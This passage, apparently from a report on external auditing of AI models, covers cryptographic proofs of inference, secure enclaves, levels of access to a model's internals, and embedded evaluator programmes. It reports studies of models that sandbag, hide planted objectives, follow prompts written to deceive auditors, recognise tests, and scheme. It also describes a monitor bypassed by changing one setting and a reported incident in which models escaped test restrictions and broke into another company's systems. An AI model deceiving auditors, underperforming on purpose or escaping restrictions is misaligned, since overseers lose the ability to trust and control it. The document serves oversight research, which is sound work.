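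Faster methods check less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares zkLLM with a method that records all the model's internal values but checks only one path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof, while the lighter method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record and much less to reveal each value. However, the lighter method reveals some of the weights to the checker, and checking a single path can miss an alteration elsewhere.

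### Secure hardware

A developer can also run the audit inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor whose encrypted memory even the computer's owner can't read. The chip computes a hash of the software in the enclave and signs it with a key that nobody can extract. Outsiders can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to confirm which software is running.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that runs in an enclave. The enclave starts from publicly available software and proves that it has done so. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted questions and scoring program. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program to the result. When customers later use the model, another enclave confirms that the model's hash matches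 the audited one and signs each reply.

Unlike the cryptographic proofs described above, this design keeps the developer from ever seeing the questions, so it can't write a filter for them or find them in its logs. Each session starts with empty memory and leaves nothing in permanent storage. The auditor could reuse a secret test as long as the published scores don't gradually reveal its answers.

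Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype by compressing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to fit into an Amazon enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the difference arose because this type of enclave couldn't use graphics chips, which run language models far more efficiently. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with secure graphics chips to cost about five times as much as ordinary use, but the secure chips available in 2025 couldn't work together to run a larger model.

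Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this means trusting the maker's secret keys, its software and its protection against attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers. A false result would then require several compromised systems, but a single compromised system could leak the model and the questions.

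### What a valid proof does not cover

If a developer masks a fault with a filter that deletes names from loan questions, the developer can still prove that the committed weights produced the replies. Customers could detect the filter if each proof had to match the exact question they typed and the exact reply they read. But chat products routinely add a hidden system prompt and run filters, so a developer would have a plausible reason to prove only the model's computation, from the text the model receives to the text it produces.

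A proof of that middle step would still expose some changes, such as an added steering vector or slightly altered weights. Either would change the calculation, so the reply would no longer match a commitment to the original model.

FlashProve-Next, designed by the independent researcher Song, covers more of the deployed system. The developer commits to its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing tokens as well as its weights, and can keep running the model with ordinary rounded arithmetic. A random sample of the calculations then has to match the commitment. The proof does not cover separate filter models unless the developer commits to those too. So far, Song has produced such a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, in 450 seconds.

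The design is also much better at catching a developer that uses a smaller model to save money than one that changes a few words. By default, it accepts a reply even if just under half of the tokens break the committed rule. In a 60-token reply about a loan, the interest rate might take up four tokens, so the developer could change 7.9% to 7.1% and still pass even if the limit were 10% of tokens. Song estimates that a 10% limit would make proving 6.6 times as expensive as the default.

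*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a bank that proves its credit scores come from an approved model. The auditor still needs other evidence to confirm where the input data came from, whether the proof addresses what the regulator asked, and whether the bank has deployed the system correctly. The proof software also needs checking. Anthropic's team used a computer to verify the mathematics behind FlashProve, but Pogorelec reports that this verification doesn't guarantee that the paper, the verified protocol and the program people run match.

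A valid proof also doesn't confirm how large a model is. Gong and colleagues show how a developer could hide a small model inside the declared structure of a large one by adding layers that pass their input through unchanged. Every proof would be valid, and the developer could charge for the large model while paying to run the small one. An audit of the model's behaviour would still apply, because the auditor and the customers would be using the same small model. But a regulator whose rules depended on model size would need other evidence of it.

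## What access to a model's internals adds to prompting

A proof can confirm which model answered the loan auditor's questions, but the auditor still sees only the answers. To find out what a filter hides, the auditor would have to run the model without it, train a copy further, or read the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Developers can allow this through structured access, which gives outsiders controlled use of more than the public product without handing over the model.

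### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues describe two levels of access beyond black-box access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights. A separate category, outside-the-box access, covers training data, code, documents and the developer's test results.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sort access by what a researcher does with it: sampling answers, fine-tuning the model (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying them, or using background material such as training data and saved versions. The researchers they interviewed thought that prompting, preferably after some fine-tuning, was enough for many evaluations at the time but might not be enough for future models.

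The table shows what each kind of access could tell the loan auditor.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could reveal about the loan chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Version without filters | Send questions straight to the model | Whether the gap returns when nothing deletes the names |
| Version without refusal training | Get answers to questions the product declines | Whether refusals were hiding a disparity |
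| Fine-tuning | Train a copy on chosen examples | Whether a little training brings back the old behaviour |
| Activations and gradients | Read the model's internal numbers and measure what influences them | Whether the name affects the rate inside the model |
| Training checkpoints | Test versions saved at different points in training | When the gap closed, and whether it also closed on fresh questions |
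| Training data and documents | Search the data and read internal test results | Whether the developer trained on the 500 published questions |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups access into three levels. Even at the lowest level, evaluators could switch off the filters, read the model's full reasoning, and test checkpoints and versions without refusal training. The middle level adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and how the filters classified each request. The highest adds activations, gradients and details of the training data. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that leading developers could already offer the middle level, but knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Most of the evidence about internal access therefore comes from models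 with public weights.

The same terms mean different things in these schemes. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. An audit report should therefore state exactly what the auditor could do.

### Why a filter leaves the trace in place

The loan chatbot's answer to a question *x* is

*O*(*M*(*I*(*x*))),

where *I* is everything that changes the question before the model reads it, *M* is the model, and *O* is everything that changes the answer afterwards. A filter that deletes names changes only *I*. An auditor with ordinary access sees the result of all three steps, and the gap is zero. An auditor who can switch off the filters sees *M*(*x*), where the gap is still 0.8 points, because the developer has not touched the weights.

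An auditor can also look inside *M*. As the model reads a question, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier to recognise a property from these numbers. They usually call it a linear probe, but "activation detector" is clearer here because it isn't a prompt. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length, the detector's score is *w* · *h*, the sum of the products of matching entries. A filter on the model's output can't remove this evidence, because the model has already computed the activations by the time the filter acts.

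Gradients show how much an output would change if an input or an internal number changed slightly. The loan auditor could use them to find which words in a question affect the advised rate most. Casper and colleagues explain that gradients also let auditors search much more efficiently for inputs on which a model fails. Without gradients, an auditor has to estimate the same information from many queries.

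Fine-tuning can reveal capabilities that refusal training hides. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The model had learned to refuse certain requests, but its weights still contained the knowledge needed to answer them.

### When internal evidence misleads

The argument that a filter leaves a trace holds only if the fault is in the weights and the patch is outside them. If a line in the system prompt caused the loan gap, the model alone would look fair even though the product was not. The auditor therefore needs to test the system both as customers receive it and with parts such as the system prompt and filters removed. Activations from the deployed system can also mislead, because when an input filter deletes the names, the model never sees them and its activations contain no trace of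 them until the auditor bypasses the filter.

A developer can also mask a fault by changing the weights, for example by training on the auditor's 500 questions until the gap closes. The model's internals may then show no sign of the fault on those questions either. An auditor with full access would still need to ask new questions or examine the training data.

Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. A repaired chatbot might still represent the fact that a name is more common among Black Americans but not use it when advising on a rate. An auditor who can modify activations can check this by replacing the activations for one name with those for another and seeing whether the rate changes. Showing that the information is absent would be stronger evidence about the model's behavior. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users'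 politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be strong evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. But one classifier's failure to find the information doesn't prove that it is absent.

### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers test these methods by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In a 2025 game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only an API. Goyal and colleagues cite this result as evidence for deeper access, but the game doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

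*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and had been further trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

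With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, all black-box, had the target model continue raw text (58.0%), write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%) or continue a prefilled answer (51.6%), with a second AI model generating many varied prompts. Tools that used the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

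These results are evidence against the idea that internal access is always better, but they don't show that a public API is enough. Many closed models no longer accept prefilled answers, and chat products don't let customers remove the chat format or generate the user's turn, so an outside auditor would need special permission to use the three best tools on such a model.

The agent also often failed to use good evidence, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A tool that examined the model's internals found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable auditor might have learned more from the same access.

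Black-box methods did worse in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which tested models that researchers had trained to secretly serve a particular party's interests. Auditors missed the loyalty unless they already knew whom the model served.

Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to faults that arise in normal training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear internal traces, which would make their models easier to audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool's gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

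### The sandbagging game

A model that sandbags performs below its real ability on a test. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a developer may release a model with weaker safeguards because it scored low. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

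A red team fine-tuned five models and named them after trees. Two of them sandbagged on at least one test, and three were benign. The red team could restore the sandbaggers' full performance, which proved that they still had the ability. A blue team, which didn't know how the models had been trained, had to identify the sandbaggers. It had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and use activation detectors, then another 80 hours when it could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

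| Model | Truth | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly without fine-tuning and two with it. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5 correct. After the first phase, the blue team wrote that it was confident Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. It was most suspicious of Yew, a copy of the small, trustworthy model it was using for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. Taylor and colleagues note that the scoring rules probably encouraged the blue team to exaggerate its certainty.

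Activation detectors did better than reading answers or varying prompts. They correctly gave Cedar elevated deception scores on many tests. But they also raised false alarms on other models, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict.

Fine-tuning was the most useful method. The blue team trained Cedar on a single correct solution from a test, which restored at least the full ability that Cedar had been hiding. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking test where it sandbagged. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, but the red team's own switch had raised it by only 13, so the training probably improved Oak as well as exposing its hidden ability. Fine-tuning also raised the score of Baobab, a benign model, by 10 points on a set of science questions, so a rise doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

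This ambiguity matters less to an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after fine-tuning is a better guide to the model's potential whether or not any capability was concealed. An auditor who wants to accuse a developer of concealment would need more evidence.

The result comes from one blue team. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and flagged none of the benign models. The red team directly trained its models to underperform, as a malicious developer might. Models that learned to sandbag in some other way could be easier or harder to catch.

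### Instructions written to deceive the auditor

*Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether audit methods still work when a model is instructed to mislead them. Of the two models used, one tailored its answers to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender, and the other followed a hidden instruction in each request without revealing it.

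An auditor tried two black-box methods and one that used activations on each of two models, for six combinations. A separate AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, then wrote system prompts to mislead the auditor, with up to 100 attempts per combination. The auditor's accuracy fell in all six. In five, its confidence stayed about the same, so it gave wrong answers with no sign that anything was amiss. The models mostly kept their secret behaviour under these prompts. The researchers had another AI system search for better black-box prompts, but this didn't recover the lost accuracy.

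This shows that a system prompt can affect a model's activations as well as its answer, because the prompt is part of the model's input. An auditor who can see and remove the system prompt could defeat this deception, which is another reason to ask for a version without the developer's additions. Removing the prompt wouldn't help if a developer had trained the same deception into the weights.

Daniels and colleagues tested only two models, and each internal method on only one of them. The AI that wrote the prompts also got feedback on how well each attempt had fooled the auditor, which a model in a real audit wouldn't have. The auditor judged each answer separately, whereas a real auditor could compare many answers from several methods and look for contradictions.

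### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, even if the developer hasn't patched anything. Auditors face a version of this problem when a model detects that someone else wrote part of its answer.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts of both kinds and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The newest model from each closed developer did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked directly, these scores don't show how often models consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer.

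Reading a model's output is a poor way to find out. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues (2025), in which one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction,

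*v* = (1/16) Σ (*h*ᵢ(user) − *h*ᵢ(evaluator)),

and they scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along it. At the best layer, this separated real chats from the questions in an honesty test with a detection score above 0.7 in all six models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on the honesty test gave no sign that the model had recognised it. Real chats also differ from test questions in topic and style, so the detector may partly be responding to that.

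Heidari and colleagues could also compare checkpoints of the two Olmo models, because the developer publishes them. The distinction between tests and real use was already present before fine-tuning and became clearer after its first stage. An auditor with only the finished model couldn't have discovered this.

According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported similar internal signs of test recognition in its own models on about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

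Auditors with internal access can partly correct for test recognition by subtracting its signal from the model's activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's, in which strengthening or suppressing such signals changed safety-relevant behaviour. If a model behaves well only when the signal is present, its good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. The intervention can also damage the model's output, as when Heidari and colleagues strengthened or suppressed the signal too much in one model and it returned empty answers.

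### How much access an audit needs

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gain from seeing more of a model, asking more questions or using more computing power. They simulated three kinds of audit, each with a small neural network as the auditor.

The first audit estimated the gap between a simple yes/no model's average predictions for two groups. When the auditor's network was reasonably large, asking more questions reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers.

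In another simulation, the developer sometimes answered a question with the model's real output and activations for a different one. An auditor who saw only yes/no answers had a detection score of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many questions it asked. Seeing the model's raw scores added 0.08 on average, and seeing all its hidden layers added about 0.11 more, bringing the average to nearly 0.7. Even an auditor with full access often could not tell altered answers from honest ones. A developer could also try to invent activations, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an answer.

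The third simulation was about spotting lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

| What the auditor saw | Transcripts | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Text and token probabilities only | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 100 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer improved detection more than having 30 times as many transcripts, and further layers added almost nothing on average. But the detectors didn't generalise well. With all the layers and the most data, they scored an average of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. An auditor who relied on such a detector could easily miss a kind of lie left out of its training.

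A regulator who wants to check a lender's model for bias should ask to run more queries before asking for the model's internals. But if the regulator is worried that the developer is altering the model's answers, more queries won't help without deeper access.

### Theft, trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about deep access, because the weights of a leading model are extremely valuable and someone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. Even an auditor who never receives the weights may be able to work some of them out. Casper and colleagues warn that outsiders could reconstruct parts of a model from certain combinations of weights and activations. They propose a procedure in which developers could object to specific requests and a third party would settle the dispute.

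A version without refusal training could help a malicious evaluator plan a cyberattack, and a list of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers. How a company selects its training data is among its main trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues point out that developers already accept a similar risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

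Some companies have also argued that deep access is unnecessary. In 2021, when the EU was drafting its AI law, Google said there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Simulations by Goyal and colleagues support this view for measuring a fairness gap, but not for detecting altered answers.

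Secure remote access addresses most of the security concerns. Casper and colleagues describe an API that runs the auditor's analysis on the developer's computers, so the weights stay there. In one version, the auditor gets full access to a mock model and mock data, writes a program to analyse them, and submits it to run on the real ones. The loan auditor could submit an activation detector this way and receive only its scores, which would reveal far less about the model than the raw activations. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access only to what the evaluator needs, and logs of everything the evaluator does.

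For work that an API can't support, auditors can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Nuclear inspectors already work on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them, according to Casper and colleagues. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, like those for financial auditors, would add legal penalties for leaks.

All of this takes up staff time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not have enough people who know how to set up such safeguards. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards to shorten negotiations. Developers could also limit the work and the risk by giving evaluators only the access their question requires. If one hidden layer gives nearly all the benefit, as it usually did in the lie-detection simulation, developers have little reason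 to provide access to the rest.

Remote access protects the developer better than it protects the auditor. The auditor sends questions and code to the developer's computers, so the developer could run them on a different model or alter the results before returning them. A secure enclave like the one Schnabl and colleagues built could protect both sides, because the developer can't see the questions and the auditor can't copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time, and that such tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

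## The terms on which outside evaluators are let in

Even an auditor with full access to a model's internals can reach a misleading result if the developer controls the terms of the audit. Suppose the loan company hires an auditor under a contract that covers only typed questions about car loans. The company chooses which version is tested and when, pays for each review and must approve the report. Without altering any answers during the test, it could remove the gap from its car-loan advice beforehand but leave it in its mortgage advice, provide a version with extra filters, replace an auditor who finds too much, or keep the findings to itself.

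An uninvited auditor avoids most of these controls. But the company's ordinary terms of use still apply, and the company can close the auditor's account.

### Independent researchers and safe harbour

Terms of use often forbid things that auditors need to do. After researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat words, ChatGPT began flagging such requests as a breach of its terms. Anthropic bans reverse engineering, which is why some Claude models refuse to repeat their reasoning. Auditors can make a test harder to recognise by dividing questions among several accounts, but these can look like the fake accounts that distillers use.

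A developer can end a study before the retest by banning the evaluator's account. In January 2024, the artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney had banned the accounts Southen was using to test whether its image generator copied film stills. Researchers who fear a ban or a lawsuit may also avoid the most revealing tests.

Longpre and colleagues proposed legal and technical safe harbours as a remedy in 2024. Under the legal one, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Under the technical one, it promises not to suspend their accounts for that work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US cybersecurity agency already recommends that organisations receiving reports of software flaws make the legal promise.

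Someone has to decide which researchers are acting in good faith, because an attacker can also claim to be a researcher. If the developer decides, it can shut out its critics. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, and that banned researchers should be able to appeal.

Registering researchers' accounts in advance creates a further problem when the developer can patch the probes, because the developer then knows whose questions to watch. A university could avoid this by keeping its list of researchers private and confirming a researcher's status only after the developer has flagged the account. The developer could still patch whatever the researcher found.

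Developers also run researcher access programmes, which give selected people extra access, such as free use of the API. OpenAI let researchers apply for temporary access to Codex after retiring it, and Anthropic accepts requests to use Claude Opus 3. These programmes help people who couldn't otherwise afford a large test or use an old model. But the developer chooses the participants, and an application that describes the planned study reveals the probe before the auditor has used it. Longpre and colleagues considered such programmes a poor substitute for independent access because they were underfunded and depended on the companies.

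Access before a launch usually goes to organisations the developer invites. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4 and lets outside teams apply their own methods. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that assessors of o3 received early versions as well as launch candidates. The organisations it worked with included the US and UK government AI safety institutes, the non-profit METR, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

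### Why testing the final version may be too late

Most outside tests look at a finished or nearly finished model. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that these tests could miss scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. According to its paper *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, to escape detection a scheming model must misbehave only when it is unlikely to get caught, and its reasoning must not give it away. A version saved earlier in training might show the same tendency openly.

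The developer's own corrections could make this worse. When staff see bad behaviour during training, they may fix the exercise that caused it, or add examples of better behaviour and continue training. Each correction can be reasonable, but after many rounds the developer has in effect trained the model to pass its staff's own tests, and some of the corrections may hide the bad behaviour without removing it.

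The loan company's staff, for example, might notice the gap in an early version and train the model on name-swapped car loans until the gap disappears from their own test. To check whether the training repaired the model, an auditor would need both the early and final versions.

Apollo Research proposes three kinds of inspection:

- Evaluators test versions saved during training.
- They examine the training data and exercises.
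- They review the developer's record of what it changed and why.

The last of these most resembles a list of patches, and Apollo Research expects it to expose fewer trade secrets than an inspection of the data. As a first step, a developer could run the evaluators' tests itself and send them the transcripts. This would be easy to arrange, but the developer would see the questions and could alter the answers.

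There is some evidence that relevant behaviour changes during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of o3 in which the model's written remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. This shows that a tendency can grow, but not that it later becomes hidden. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that scheming might be invisible throughout. Apollo also plans to carry out assessments during training, so it has an interest in the demand for them.

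Testing before release also misses harm that a model causes inside the company. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped the restrictions on an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final version could have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development.

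### From the first pilots to the September pledges

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its staff, systems or training process. METR carried out the first such assessment of a leading developer in March 2026. One person spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one setting was enough to route an agent's activity around the monitoring. METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

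In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They planned two days on site but needed six, which OpenAI allowed. They couldn't question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. With about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to go through, they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

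In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access. The evaluators would have desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Amodei also proposed that a developer could redact material from the evaluators' reports if it was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of access on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

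The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded on 18 September with an open letter. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's internal assessors, a direct line to its board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities.

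Four days later OpenAI published its own principles. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that assessors could examine OpenAI's safety arguments at every stage from training to public release. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

Giving a developer time to fix a dangerous weakness before others learn of it protects the public, but the developer may use that time to patch only the probe that exposed it. Evaluators should therefore report the system as they first found it and withhold some questions from the developer to test the fix.

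### The dispute over publication

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

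If "approves" means that Anthropic can block a report, that power goes well beyond the redactions Amodei had proposed. To redact a report, a company has to identify the sensitive material, but it could veto the report without identifying any.

A Russian-language summary of the Reuters report, *OpenAI и Anthropic скрывают риски ИИ*, adds that the companies were considering having staff supervise evaluators and barring evaluators from simultaneously working for rival developers. The second rule would reduce leaks, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on one company and make it harder for them to compare developers' practices.

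Outside evaluators have continued to publish findings from their work at Anthropic. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much the company uses AI to speed up its own development. The assessment raised concern that the leading companies are close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

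### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. OpenAI presented its agreements with them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that has since gained a deadline for hiring outside auditors. The table draws on the organisations' announcements and on statements Mowshowitz quotes.

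| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities, within that run and the agreed access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
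| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce can run some of its own tests, but OpenAI selects the models and internal evaluations Transluce may review. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no fee, but it relies on OpenAI for computing power, devices and a place to work. The published terms don't specify who could end the pilot early.

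Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce may say which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, and Transluce can take disputes to it. OpenAI can still steer the assessment under these terms, but it is harder to do so without the public finding out.

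Apollo Research negotiated similar rights, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

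Critics said this was far from the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's evaluators must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. An employee worried about a hidden filter might not come forward on those terms.

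OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's pledge.

The four organisations also differ in how independent their work is. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. The work may make the models safer, but outsiders can't use it as an audit unless Goodfire publishes enough for them to judge the models.

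### Apollo Research's complaint in December

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo Research said publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI now considered the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and said the company was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Both statements appear in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

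The two sides may partly be talking about different stages. OpenAI had promised in its announcement that the first stage of the assessment would include access to "selected" models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers. Chen referred to "initial" access, so more may follow. Still, access to one part of one model's training is hard to reconcile with a promise of several models.

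The narrower scope would matter because Apollo Research is supposed to assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The company could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence from part of one training run could help assess the first claim, but only for that part. It would reveal almost nothing about the third claim, which concerns what models did after training. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo Research had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

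Talks were continuing as of 5 December, so the final scope may be wider. Either way, Apollo Research's agreement allows it to state in its reports which questions it couldn't assess.

### Assurance levels and the timing of audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At levels 2 and 3, auditors get progressively more access and take less on trust. At level 4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

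The level needed to catch a masked fault depends on how the developer masked it. A level 1 auditor could find a filter that deletes names by testing the loan chatbot with and without it, if the contract allowed both tests. The same auditor would probably miss a version served only to the auditor's account, because a short audit relies on the company to supply the right system. At levels 2 and 3, auditors could check the company's claims against more of its records and with more of its staff, which would make such a deception harder to maintain.

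Only level 4 is meant to rule out deception by a determined developer. Auditors would need a way to confirm that the system they test is the one customers use, but current cryptographic proofs don't cover every filter and routing rule. The November pilots seem closer to the bottom of the scale. They give evaluators unusual access, but for a fixed period and within limits that OpenAI sets.

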